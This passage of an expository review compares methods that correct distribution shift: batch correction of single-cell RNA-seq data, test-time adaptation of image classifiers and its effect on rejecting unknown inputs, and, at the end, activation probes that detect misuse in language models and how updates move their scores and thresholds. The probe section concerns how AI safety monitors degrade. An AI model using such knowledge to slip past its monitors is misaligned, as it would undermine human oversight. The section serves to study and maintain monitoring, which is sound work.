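Harmony summarises each cell by its position along the main directions of variation, then groups the cells into overlapping clusters, favouring clusters that mix batches. Within each cluster, it calculates how far each batch lies from the shared centre and moves the cells to close the gap. It repeats the clustering and correction until the result settles. If inflamed cells occur only in a patient's batch, putting them in their own cluster would leave that cluster with just one batch, so Harmony favours grouping them with ordinary cells of the same type. The correction then moves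 the two groups together.

The prevalence problem also arises here. Unlike exact matching, all three methods allow the mix of cells to differ somewhat between batches, but each needs a way to identify corresponding cells across batches. A new cell state in one batch can look very much like an existing state altered by a batch effect.

### Inflammation that vanished in arthritis patients

*Alignment of single-cell RNA-seq samples without overcorrection using kernel density matching* introduced Dmatch and tested it on blood samples from a healthy person and patients with autoimmune diseases, including rheumatoid arthritis. In some patients, white blood cells called monocytes expressed *IL1B*, a gene that promotes inflammation. Dmatch preserved this signal, and fastMNN, a faster version of MNN, partly preserved it. Aligning the samples with Harmony, Seurat or scMerge removed it.

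The study also compared activated T cells (a type of immune cell) with other T cells in one arthritis patient's sample. A difference within a single sample cannot come from a batch effect between samples, so a good alignment should preserve it. Dmatch and fastMNN preserved the differences, but scMerge shrank them, and after Harmony they no longer matched the unaligned data. In a comparison of activated cells from one patient with other cells from a second patient, the expected rise in three activation genes was smaller after scMerge and reversed after Harmony.

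The within-sample test is persuasive because it has a built-in reference. The comparison between people is weaker evidence, since nobody knows exactly how large the true differences were, and researchers introducing a method are likely to choose tests that suit it. Harmony corrects the cells' positions, not their gene counts, so results for individual genes depend on how researchers use those positions.

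When researchers plant a signal in the data themselves, they know what a correction method should preserve. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *scCobra allows contrastive cell embedding learning with domain adaptation*, took human immune data from several batches and, in one batch only, altered the data for antiviral genes in one type of T cell. The altered cells stood for infected ones and should have stayed separate from the normal cells, but Seurat and Harmony both merged the two groups. On a scale where 0 means no overcorrection, both scored above 0.35 for these cells, while the researchers' own neural network, scCobra, scored 0.038. Another method, Scanorama, scored 0 but left cells of the same type scattered by batch, so a low score can simply mean that a method corrected very little.

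### Correcting a batch effect that isn't there

In *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*, Antonsson and Melsted (2025) tested what eight of these methods do when there is nothing to correct. They took public datasets of human blood and intestine and of mouse brain and heart, and randomly labelled half the cells in each as batch A and the other half as batch B. They then ran the methods with these labels, repeating the procedure 25 times for each dataset. A well-calibrated method should have left the data almost unchanged.

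Most did not. For each cell, the researchers looked up its 30 nearest neighbours before and after correction. MNN and two other methods, LIGER and scVI, moved cells so much that, on average, none of the original 30 remained among the nearest 30. As a baseline, the researchers discarded half of the sequencing reads in one batch of the blood and heart data. Only ComBat and Harmony consistently changed the cell clusters less than discarding the reads did.

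The false labels also created false findings. In one blood dataset, the researchers tested 2,000 genes for differences between two types of immune cell. The original data showed 179 differences, or 154 when the statistical model included the batch label. After correction with MNN or Seurat, the data showed more than 800. In the intestinal data, the count rose from about 200 to about 1,900 with MNN, Seurat and ComBat when the model included the label.

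ComBat preserved clusters as well as Harmony did. On the blood data, ComBat scored 0.93 on the adjusted Rand index and Harmony scored 0.92, where 1 means two groupings agree perfectly and 0 is about what chance would give. But ComBat produced false findings among genes, so Harmony was the only method that did well on every test and the only one Antonsson and Melsted recommend.

They offer a partial explanation. Harmony was the only method they found that reduces its correction when the batches are already balanced among similar cells. When they changed its settings to try to turn this feature off, it performed worse. Harmony also does not change the gene counts, so it cannot introduce errors into them directly.

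This is a good test for false corrections, and the researchers had no method of their own to promote. But a program that did nothing would get a perfect score. Random halves also contain the same cell types and states, so the main experiment could not show what happens to a state that exists in only one batch. In a second experiment, the researchers halved the activity of 100 genes in one cell type in one batch, and the methods showed the same patterns. But the researchers treated this change as a batch effect, not as biology that a method should preserve.

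### Why mixing scores reward overcorrection

Developers have often judged correction methods by how thoroughly they mix the batches. One such score, LISI, looks at the cells around each cell and calculates the effective number of batches among them. If batch $b$ makes up a share $p_b$ of the neighbours, the score is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_b p_b^2}.$$

With two batches, the LISI score ranges from 1, when a cell's neighbours all come from one batch, to 2, when they are evenly mixed. Another score, kBET, tests whether the mixture of batches around each cell matches the mixture in the whole dataset.

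Suppose batch 1 contains 1,000 resting monocytes, and batch 2 contains 800 resting and 200 inflamed ones. A correct alignment mixes the resting cells and keeps the inflamed ones apart. Around a resting cell, 56% of the neighbours come from batch 1 and 44% from batch 2, so the score is 1.98. Around an inflamed cell, every neighbour comes from batch 2, so the score is 1. The average over all 2,000 cells is 1.88. If a method instead scatters the inflamed cells among the resting ones, every neighbourhood is evenly mixed and the average rises to 2.00, about what a program would score by replacing every cell's data with random noise.

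The correct result ranks lower because the score counts every difference between batches as an error, including real biological differences. An engineer would make the same mistake by choosing a correction for a deployed model based on how closely the new features match the training features.

Benchmarks therefore add scores for preserved biology. These usually measure whether cells with the same expert label still cluster together and apart from other types, using metrics such as the adjusted Rand index. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis*, combined both kinds of score in a weighted average and compared methods on 11 datasets. Harmony did best overall, and only it and ResPAN scored better on average than the uncorrected data. Several large pretrained models scored worse than no correction, partly because they preserved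 less biology.

The added scores help, but they protect only labelled differences. If experts labelled both the inflamed and resting cells above as "monocyte", merging them would not lower the score. Keeping them apart could even lower it, because that would split one labelled type into two clusters. When scores are averaged, better mixing can also make up for lost biology. *A Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Batch Integration Metrics and sBEE* (2026) criticizes existing scores more generally for capturing only part of the quality of an integration and often resting on unstated assumptions.

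### Reference genes as a warning of overcorrection

*Reference-informed evaluation of batch correction for single-cell omics data with overcorrection awareness* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces RBET, a score that does not need a label for every cell. RBET uses reference genes, which should have similar activity in all the cell types and conditions under study. Many are housekeeping genes, which carry out functions every cell needs. RBET tests whether the corrected batches still differ on these genes, and a lower score is better.

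To test it, Hu and colleagues simulated two batches with nine cell types and corrected them with Seurat, raising the number of neighbours $k$ from 1 to 200. At 200, Seurat had split one type of monocyte into two clusters and merged a rare immune cell type with some of the T cells. The RBET value fell until $k$ reached 3, then rose as the overcorrection worsened. Neither kBET nor LISI showed this reversal. RBET could detect the overcorrection because heavy correction also distorted the reference genes, which should have stayed stable.

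They then used the three scores to choose between six correction methods on six real datasets, and judged each choice by analyzing the corrected data, for example by checking whether cells followed known paths of development. By their account, RBET chose well all six times, and LISI and kBET three times each. On T cells from 40 cancer samples, kBET gave every method a value of 1, so it could not rank them.

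RBET improves on mixing scores, but it detects overcorrection only indirectly. A correction that removed an inflammatory signal and left the housekeeping genes intact might not raise the RBET value. The reference genes must also be stable. In cells with high c-Myc, where expression of almost every gene rises, housekeeping genes may well rise too, and RBET would then treat a real biological difference between batches as a batch effect.

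### Why the studies disagree about Harmony

Harmony is the only method that Antonsson and Melsted recommend and the best overall in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, yet it erased or reversed disease signals in the Dmatch comparison and merged the planted infection with normal cells. The studies measured different things:

| Test | Real difference between the batches? | Result for Harmony |
|---|---|---|
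| Random halves of one dataset | No | The least change overall of eight methods |
| Weighted score on 11 datasets | Yes, but only labelled cell types count | Best overall |
| Arthritis and other patients | Yes, inflamed and activated cells | Inflammatory signal lost, activation reversed |
| Virus response planted in one batch | Yes, by design | Merged with normal cells |

(Hu and colleagues did not test Harmony, because RBET needs corrected values for genes and Harmony returns only positions.)

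Harmony corrects less when batches are balanced among similar cells, which can explain both its successes and its failures. Random halves are balanced everywhere, so it changes them little. When a disease state appears in only one batch, Harmony has no information about whether biology or equipment caused the imbalance, and it applies its full correction where the real difference lies. Passing the random-halves test is therefore good evidence that a method won't invent differences, but very weak evidence that it will preserve a new one.

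A laboratory that cares about new disease states should give most weight to tests like the planted virus response, though the result may depend on which genes the researchers alter and how strongly. Zhao and colleagues repeated their test with monocytes and a set of influenza genes. Harmony and Seurat failed again. scVI failed too, although it had kept the two groups of T cells apart in the earlier test, less clearly than scCobra did.

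### Uncorrected data mislead too

Defenders of batch correction can reply that leaving the data uncorrected also produces errors, often more of them. Zhao and colleagues compared samples from two healthy people in a liver-cancer dataset and expected no important biological differences between them. They found 470 genes with different activity in the raw data, compared with 66 after correction with scVI, 40 with Harmony and 30 with scCobra. A researcher comparing a patient with a healthy person in the raw data could easily mistake hundreds of such differences for effects of the disease.

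The reply is right about the raw data, but the lowest count of differing genes isn't necessarily the best. Two healthy people do differ in some genes, and a method that erased every difference would produce a count of zero. In the same study, Harmony removed more than 90% of the differences between healthy samples but also erased the planted infection, so removing those differences is weak evidence that a method preserves real biology.

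Corrected data can also be more useful for medicine. Zhao and colleagues used genes that differed between two liver samples to sort patients into high-risk and low-risk groups. The groups' survival differed more clearly with any of the five corrections than with raw data. But in COVID-19 data, only scCobra preserved the antiviral response that distinguished patients from healthy people, while the other four corrections, including Seurat and Harmony, did not.

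Antonsson and Melsted advise using corrected data to group the cells, then testing genes on the original counts with batch included in the statistical model. In their blood data, this removed much of the problem, because most of the false findings from MNN and Seurat came from altered counts rather than altered clusters. If alignment has merged inflamed and resting monocytes into one cluster, comparing whole clusters will still miss the distinction. But a researcher can find the cells that express *IL1B* by checking the original counts within the cluster.

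## Image classifiers that adapt during use and their ability to reject unknown inputs

A biologist who suspects that a correction has merged two cell types can go back to the original counts. There is less time to check a classifier that adapts during use, because it corrects each batch as it arrives and outputs its answers immediately. If the correction hides an input from an unknown class, the classifier will already have given a wrong answer by the time anyone checks.

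The best-known method, Tent, combines statistics matching with a separate operation. Many studies report only their combined effect, so it is easy to blame matching for damage the other operation caused.

### How Tent works

Tent dates from 2021 and changes only the normalisation layers of a network. With batch normalisation, it goes through these steps for each incoming batch:

1. Compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each feature over the batch, and use them in place of the stored training values.
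2. Run the batch through the network and output the predictions.
3. Calculate the entropy of each prediction and average it over the batch.
4. Change each layer's learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ slightly, in the direction that lowers this average, and keep the new values for the next batch.

Step 1 matches statistics as AdaBN does, but one batch at a time. Below, "re-estimation" refers to step 1, and "the entropy step" refers to steps 3 and 4 together.

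The entropy step needs no labels. It makes the model more confident in the class it already favours, which often helps on damaged images of known classes because that class is usually right. When an image belongs to an unknown class, none of the model's classes is right, so any gain in confidence is a mistake.

### Higher accuracy and weaker detection

Li and Shelhamer measured both effects on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of severe damage. Each batch held 100 of these photographs and 100 unknown-class images with the same damage, either street numbers or photographs from CIFAR-100. Besides Tent, they tested four methods that choose which images to learn from:

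- SAR skips images whose predictions have high entropy, then skips those that would make the updates unstable.
- OSTTA skips images on which the model becomes less confident after an update.
- SoTTA learns only from images that the model classifies with high confidence.
- UniEnt sorts images into known and unknown, then lowers entropy for the known group and raises it for the unknown group.

| Method | Accuracy, street numbers in the batch | AUROC for street numbers | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 in the batch | AUROC for CIFAR-100 |
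|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 77.9% | 81.7% | 77.6% |
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.0% | 87.2% | 77.0% |
| OSTTA | 85.1% | 74.5% | 86.7% | 77.6% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 68.1% | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| SAR | 85.5% | 80.9% | 86.8% | 80.3% |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 87.2% | 85.6% | 81.5% |

With street numbers in the batch, Tent gained 3.6 points of accuracy but lost 7.9 points of AUROC. SoTTA had the highest accuracy and the lowest AUROC, probably because of its filter. Unknown images that get confident predictions pass the filter, and learning from them makes the model more confident about similar images.

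Tent lost almost no AUROC when the unknown images came from CIFAR-100. This is surprising, because one might expect very different images, such as street numbers, to be easier to reject, and the unadapted model did about equally well on both sets. Li and Shelhamer suggest that learning from similar images helps with the known classes, or at least doesn't interfere with them. Consistent with this, Tent's accuracy was 87.9% with no unknown images, 87.2% with CIFAR-100 and 85.3% with street numbers. A developer who tests an adapting model only on unknown inputs that resemble the training data could therefore miss most of the problem.

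### Abstention thresholds after adaptation

A deployed model uses a single threshold to decide when to abstain, and engineers usually choose the one that gives the highest accuracy on known classes. Abstaining on a known image can only count as an error, so a model with this threshold almost never abstains. Li and Shelhamer found that rejection of unknown images then falls to nearly zero.

They also chose thresholds that maximised the average of the share of known images that the model accepted and classified correctly and the share of unknown images that it rejected. Using entropy as the score, Tent got 70% of known images right and rejected 60% of the unknown images, which were street numbers. UniEnt got 65% right and rejected 90%. Thresholds tuned on four other kinds of damage matched those tuned on the test data, so a threshold can carry over from one kind of damage to another. But this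 tuning requires examples of unknown images, and a hospital has none for a disease that has not appeared yet.

A fixed limit can miss most unknown images. SAR's built-in entropy limit rejected only 9% of street-number images, while the best entropy threshold rejected 78.5%. However, the better threshold also reduced correct answers on known images from 82% to 66%. The AUROC of 80.9% does not reveal this difference. SAR uses its limit to choose which images to learn from, not to abstain, but an engineer could easily reuse it for that purpose.

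The entropy step can also make an old confidence threshold obsolete. Suppose a hospital's model sends an image to a doctor when its confidence is below 80%. If the top class's logit is 1 higher than that of the only other plausible class, the confidence is 73%, so a doctor sees the image. If adaptation then doubles all the logits, the confidence rises to 88% and the model classifies the image without a doctor, although the image contains no more evidence for that class. Re-estimation also changes confidence. After a week of adaptation, a threshold set before deployment may no longer send the same kinds of cases to doctors.

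### More unknown inputs and other normalisation layers

Li and Shelhamer then varied the share of unknown images in a much harder test. They tested a network on ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of damage in turn, without resetting it, and mixed in unknown images from ImageNet-O, a collection of similar objects from other classes. The unadapted network had an accuracy of 18.2% and an AUROC of 43.5%, which is below chance.

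As the share of unknown images rose from 25% to 75%, Tent's accuracy fell from 7.2% to 4.0% and its AUROC from 45.2% to 39.2%. Tent's accuracy was only 9.6% even without unknown images, so they were not the only cause of its poor performance. UniEnt's accuracy fell proportionally less, from 36.7% to 32.4%. Its AUROC rose from 47.2% to 53.6%, so Li and Shelhamer's conclusion that detection consistently worsens as the share rises is too broad.

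Li and Shelhamer also sent unknown images in bursts, with one to three all-unknown batches between batches of known images. Longer bursts made only a small difference. During the first burst, the average loss fell by 0.018 on unknown images and 0.0035 on known ones, so the model seemed to be growing more confident about the images it should have rejected. But the individual changes varied by far more than these averages. They leave open whether normalisation or the entropy updates explain why the methods are sensitive to mixed batches but not to bursts.

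Their comparison of normalisation layers gives a partial answer. All three networks below used SAR:

| Normalisation layer | What each mean and spread covers | Accuracy at 25% and 75% unknown | AUROC at 25% and 75% unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch (ResNet-50) | One feature across the whole batch | 29.6%, 18.4% | 41.4%, 43.8% |
| Group (ResNet-50) | A group of features within one image | 35.3%, 28.7% | 51.3%, 52.9% |
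| Layer (vision transformer) | All the features of one image patch | 54.4%, 55.6% | 69.3%, 71.0% |

With group or layer normalisation, the other images in a batch do not affect an image's statistics. Accuracy still fell by 6.6 points with group normalisation, so this loss must have come through the updates. It fell by 11.2 points with batch normalisation, so contaminated statistics probably added to the harm. The layer-normalised network was the most stable, but this may be because it also has a different architecture.

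### Separating re-estimation from the entropy step

The paper that introduced ROSETTA, a newer adaptation method, has the most useful comparison because Zhao and colleagues also tested re-estimation alone. The figures below are AUROCs. The unknown images were pictures of street numbers for the two CIFAR collections and images from ImageNet-O for the other two, all with the same kinds of damage as the known images.

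| Known classes | No adaptation | Re-estimation only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.9% | 80.4% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.6% | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 53.8% | 61.1% | 49.8% |
| ImageNet | 49.6% | 55.9% | 51.3% |

In all four tests, matching statistics through re-estimation improved detection, and adding the entropy step then lowered it by roughly 5 to 15 points. Re-estimation also improved accuracy in every test, for example from 28.2% to 43.6% on ImageNet. It probably helps detection because severe damage makes known images look unfamiliar, and re-estimation undoes much of this, so the truly unknown images are easier to pick out. The earlier scanner example showed the same benefit when few inputs were unknown.

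(Tent did worse on CIFAR-10 here than in Li and Shelhamer's test, although the unadapted scores were the same. Li and Shelhamer reset the model before each new kind of damage, and Zhao and colleagues apparently did not.)

A second study supports this conclusion. Yang and colleagues, who developed the method DOCO, ran Tent on a vision transformer with layer normalisation, so there were no batch statistics to re-estimate. They averaged the results over 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet and six sets of unknown images:

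| Share of unknown images | Tent's accuracy | Tent's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.1% | Not applicable |
| 10% | 51.2% | 65.3% |
| 50% | 22.4% | 50.9% |

Without adaptation, accuracy was 49.8% and AUROC about 68%. The entropy step alone can therefore severely reduce both accuracy and detection when many of the inputs are unknown. The one exception was SSB-Hard, whose classes closely resemble the known ones. On that set, Tent raised AUROC from 56.3% to 62.5% and accuracy to 55.3%, which agrees with the CIFAR-100 result above.

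### Why lowering entropy weakens detection

Zhao and colleagues explain the damage by looking at the final layer. Ignoring any constant offset, the logit for class $c$ is

$$\ell_c = \|w_c\|\,\|a\|\cos\theta_c,$$

where $a$ is the image's feature vector, $w_c$ is the weight vector for the class and $\theta_c$ is the angle between them. To make a prediction more confident, the network has to widen the gaps between logits. The weights $w_c$ stay fixed during adaptation. That leaves two options: turn the feature vector towards the right class, or make it longer.

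According to one analysis, the entropy step mostly makes the feature vector longer. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images mixed with images of street numbers, the average length (the norm) grew steadily during adaptation for both known and unknown images, and it stayed stable without adaptation. This matters because trained networks usually produce longer feature vectors for known classes than for unknown ones, so length is a useful cue for a monitor.

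This explanation is good but incomplete. If every vector became twice as long, ranking images by length would give exactly the same order as before, and so the same AUROC. But a ranking by confidence can change. Consider a model with ten classes and two images:

| Image | Logits | Confidence | Confidence after logits triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat that looks somewhat like a dog | "Cat" leads "dog" by 1 and all others by 10 | 73% | 95% |
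| An unknown object | One class leads all nine others by 2 | 45% | 98% |

Before the change, a threshold of 60% accepts the cat and rejects the unknown object. Afterwards, the model is more confident about the unknown object than about the cat, so no confidence threshold can accept the cat while rejecting the other. Multiplying the logits makes confidence depend mostly on how far the second-highest logit is below the highest, and the unknown object has many competing classes but none with a logit close to the highest.

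### When re-estimation itself weakens rejection

Other results are less favourable to re-estimation. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation*, tested it with five sets of unknown images. They reported the share of unknown images rejected:

| Unknown images | CIFAR-100 as known classes: before, after | CIFAR-10 as known classes: before, after |
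|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 99.99%, 93.3% | 99.96%, 60.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 46.8%, 93.2% | 91.1%, 69.6% |
| Street numbers | 91.7%, 95.4% | 90.9%, 80.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 86.7%, 89.7% | 77.5%, 75.2% |
| The other CIFAR collection | 87.9%, 89.9% | 76.6%, 73.3% |

Re-estimation doubled the rejection of handwritten digits and improved three other results when the known classes came from CIFAR-100, but it lowered rejection for all five sets when they came from CIFAR-10.

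These percentages are the share of images rejected at a threshold, not AUROCs. Lin and colleagues measured the angle between each image's features and the nearest class direction, grouped each batch's angles into two clusters, and rejected the images in the cluster with the larger angles. The threshold therefore changes with every batch. AUROC can rise while the share rejected at such a threshold falls, so the drop for street numbers does not contradict the small gain Zhao and colleagues measured. The set-ups also differ in that Lin and colleagues adapted the model using only images that a first split of this kind had classed as known, and their street numbers appear to have been undamaged.

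Contaminated statistics explain the noise result well. Lin and colleagues also measured how widely the features of known images scatter within their classes. On CIFAR-10, this scatter was 0.74 without adaptation. After re-estimation, it rose to 1.52 with random noise in the stream but fell to 0.62 with street numbers. Accuracy on known classes fell from 69% to 39% with noise and rose from 64% to 69% with street numbers. The split evidently did not keep enough of the noise out of the statistics.

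But this does not explain the big improvement for handwritten digits on CIFAR-100, where the known features became slightly more scattered. Accuracy on known classes still rose a little, from 24.8% to 26.1%, so the model probably wasn't just rejecting more of everything. Lin and colleagues offer no explanation. The effect of re-estimation seems to depend on which unknown inputs arrive, so a good result on one set is weak evidence of a good result on another.

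Adding the entropy step to re-estimation did almost no harm in their tests, changing the share of images rejected by less than 4 percentage points in all ten cases. Sorting the images first may have helped. Their score also depends only on the direction of the feature vectors, so longer vectors would not affect it, which fits the explanation by Zhao and colleagues.

### Changing the outputs

One remedy that requires no sorting is to replace softmax. Softmax probabilities must add up to 100%, so some class always gets a sizeable share. Li and Shelhamer instead used a separate sigmoid function for each class, so all the probabilities can be low at once. They retrained only the final layer, and accuracy on undamaged images was practically unchanged, at 93.90% compared with 93.91%.

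Using sigmoid outputs raised Tent's AUROC for street numbers from 70.0% to 83.0% and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The entropy step works differently with these outputs because, if every class has a probability below 50%, the model can lower the entropy by pushing all of them towards zero. This amounts to a confident prediction that the input belongs to none of the classes.

Whether sigmoid outputs help depends on the score the monitor uses. They raised Tent's average of known and unknown accuracy from 62.0% to 74.8% when the score was the largest class probability. They lowered it from 65.0% to 61.4% when the score was entropy, probably because a confident "none of these" also has low entropy. Sigmoid outputs also failed to prevent the collapse on ImageNet. With half the images unknown, accuracy was 7.0%, compared with 15.1% for the same model without adaptation.

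### Sorting inputs before adapting

UniEnt does best in Li and Shelhamer's street-number test because it treats known and unknown images differently. It measures how similar each image's features are to the nearest class, fits two overlapping bell curves to these scores, and assigns each image to one of the curves. It then trains the model to be confident about the images in the higher-similarity group and uncertain about the rest.

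An unknown image wrongly sorted into the known group makes the model more confident about unknown inputs. If a known image is sorted into the unknown group, the model becomes less able to recognise a class it had learned. ROSETTA limits this loss of recognition. For images that look known, it adds a term that turns their features towards the class direction. For images that look unknown, it shortens the feature vectors instead of forcing the probabilities to be even.

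Zhao and colleagues added these parts to Tent one at a time on CIFAR-10. Restricting the entropy step to images that looked known, and adding a term to keep the model from predicting only a few classes, raised AUROC from 65.4% to 81.8%. Adding the direction term raised it to 85.6%, and then adding the length term raised it to 93.8%. The length term lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, so ROSETTA reduces the conflict between the two goals but doesn't remove it.

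Both methods do much better where sorting is easier. The table uses the sorting accuracy that Zhao and colleagues measured for a two-curve model like UniEnt's:

| Known classes | Images sorted correctly | AUROC, re-estimation only | AUROC, UniEnt | AUROC, ROSETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.7% | 80.4% | 92.3% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.7% | 72.5% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 59.2% | 61.1% | 63.9% | 64.0% |
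| ImageNet | 55.4% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 57.4% |

ROSETTA's AUROC is 13 to 19 points higher than that of re-estimation alone on the two CIFAR datasets, but only 1 to 3 points higher on the other two. Four datasets can't prove that poor sorting causes the smaller gains, because a harder dataset makes both sorting and detection harder. Still, a team with a large and varied set of classes should not expect the gains reported on CIFAR.

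### Matching only the inputs that look known

DOCO, described earlier, matches statistics using only known-looking images and penalizes changes in how similar the images are to one another. It has no entropy step. It sorts each batch with the same kind of two-cluster split that Lin and colleagues used, then adjusts eight learned vectors, called prompts, in the transformer's input to make its correction. It needs only 300 images to estimate the training statistics. It also applies the adjusted prompts to the unknown-looking cluster to remove the same damage from those images.

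On ImageNet with half the images unknown, DOCO raised average accuracy from 49.8% to 61.5% and AUROC from 68.0% to 82.7%. UniEnt combined with EATA, another adaptation method, reached 57.8% and 77.0%. This is the best evidence here that matching and detection can improve together.

Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They scored each version with the harmonic mean of accuracy and AUROC:

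| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.4% |
| Match the whole mixed batch | 64.0% |
| Match only known-looking images | 65.1% |
| The same, and apply the prompts to the other images | 68.5% |
| Full method, with the similarity penalty | 70.1% |

Matching the whole batch to training statistics, unknown images included, worked much better than not adapting. Separating out the unknown-looking images added only about one point by itself. Most of the remaining gain came from applying the correction to the unknown-looking cluster, which probably contains many known images placed there by mistake.

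That last step assumes that all the images in a batch have the same damage. This is true in the benchmark, because Yang and colleagues applied the same damage to known and unknown images, but it may not be true in a hospital. If patients with a new disease come from a clinic with its own scanner, a correction learned from other patients' images could distort theirs.

ClassReST addresses a different weakness, shown in the counterexample above, where the statistics match perfectly but every answer is wrong. Before deployment, Bian and colleagues train a small network on labelled pairs of clean and damaged images. It learns to adjust features in an early part of the transformer so that the damaged image produces the same preferences between classes as the clean one. During deployment, this network stays fixed while a more stable version of DOCO does the adapting.

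In the earlier test with four mixed kinds of damage, the full system did better than DOCO on both measures:

| System | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC for unknown images |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.5% | 57.2% |
| DOCO | 54.1% | 73.0% |
| ClassReST | 61.0% | 78.1% |

The trained network itself added 5.5 points of accuracy and 2.2 points of AUROC, so the steadier adaptation also helped. On known images, the network corrected 2,274 wrong predictions and changed 745 correct ones to wrong ones. The advantage over DOCO was smaller when the four kinds of damage arrived one after another, at 2.8 points of accuracy and 1.1 points of AUROC.

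### How often the first sorting is wrong

ClassReST still begins with DOCO's split. The counts that Bian and colleagues published imply that this split initially and wrongly put about 40% of the records of known-class images in the unknown group. If a hospital sent that whole group to its doctors, they would have to review about two in five ordinary cases.

Much of that review would still be worthwhile. Before the trained network's correction, the model misclassified about 74% of the known images in the unknown group, compared with 25% of those in the known group. The split therefore detects likely errors reasonably well, even though it detects unknown classes poorly. However, because of this split, the matching learns mostly from images that the model already handles well, which may not represent the damage in the rest of the batch.

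DOCO's clustering also produces two groups when a batch contains no unknown images. This reduces accuracy only slightly, because the model still classifies both groups. Without unknown images, DOCO scored 60.6% on ImageNet. But a monitor that treated every image in the second group as unknown would raise many false alarms on such batches.

An engineer can also adapt only the detector and leave the classifier unchanged. *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that stores the features of the training images and scores each new image by its distance from its nearest neighbours in this memory. When an image scores well past the threshold, the detector adds it to the memory and marks it so that similar images later score as more unusual.

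An example with one measurement per input shows the benefit of adjusting the threshold during use. Known inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and unknown inputs cluster around 2. A threshold of 1.96, set using only known inputs, misses nearly half of the unknown ones. Lowering it to 1.35 after some unknown inputs have arrived catches 90% of unknown inputs and still accepts 91% of known ones. On image benchmarks, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the method reduced the share of unknown images wrongly accepted by 23% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet, compared with earlier detectors.

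This approach doesn't match statistics, so it cannot hide a shift in that way, but it also doesn't improve accuracy on damaged images. It too relies on its own initial scores. If a new scanner makes some ordinary X-rays score as unknown, the detector will store them as examples of unknown inputs and become more likely to reject ordinary X-rays from later patients.

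## Activation probes on language models after updates and traffic changes

Test-time adaptation changes a model slightly with every batch, but developers of language models more often replace the whole model with a new version. A monitor built for the old version then reads activations it was not fitted to, and its alarm threshold may flag a different share of prompts than the developers intended.

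### How an update moves a probe's scores

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A simple probe averages one layer's activations over the tokens, standardises them and computes a weighted sum:

$$s = b + \sum_j w_j\,\frac{h_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

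Here $h_j$ is the average of activation $j$ over the prompt, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are its mean and standard deviation over the prompts used to fit the probe. The weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ come from training. A high score suggests a harmful prompt. Engineers set the threshold $T$ at the score that only 1% of a set of harmless prompts reach.

Companies already use such probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) state in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the deployment of probes to detect misuse in public versions of Google's Gemini. Probes add little computation because the model already computes the activations. In one of the paper's designs, the probe settles the clear cases and a language model judges the uncertain ones, less than 10% of prompts. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports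 that Anthropic has also deployed a system of this kind.

If a model update adds the same amount $d_j$ to standardised activation $j$ for every prompt, every score changes by $\sum_j w_j d_j$, whether the prompt is harmful or harmless. In the example below, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. The threshold is 2.33.

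| Change in every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 98.3% |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 98.3% |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 98.3% |

AUROC stays the same because the ranking does. The share of prompts flagged changes because every score moved and $T$ did not.

### Fine-tuning harms ranking more than quantisation does

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes on the updated models. Some updates used quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with less precision so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Others used fine-tuning, which trains the model further,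 through either LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

| Update | Tests in which AUROC fell by at least 5 points | Tests in which AUROC ended below 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three families | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

How much the probes worsened also depended on what they were meant to detect. AUROC fell by at least 5 points in 57% of tests for personal information, but in only 8% of tests for requests the model should refuse. One reason may be that some of the fine-tuning specifically changed how the models handle personal information.

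The mild effect of quantisation fits the results of *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026), which varied only the numerical precision and the number of prompts processed together. When probes read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of their verdicts changed. The rate rose to 2.8% when they read text that the model was generating, mainly because rounding differences sometimes led the model to write different words. The change in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because new errors and new correct verdicts partly cancelled out.

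Fine-tuning usually moved the information that Duan's probes relied on without destroying it. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Retraining needs labels, so Duan also tried realignment, which doesn't. He ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. Probes needed repair in 111 of 216 tests, and realignment succeeded in all 111.

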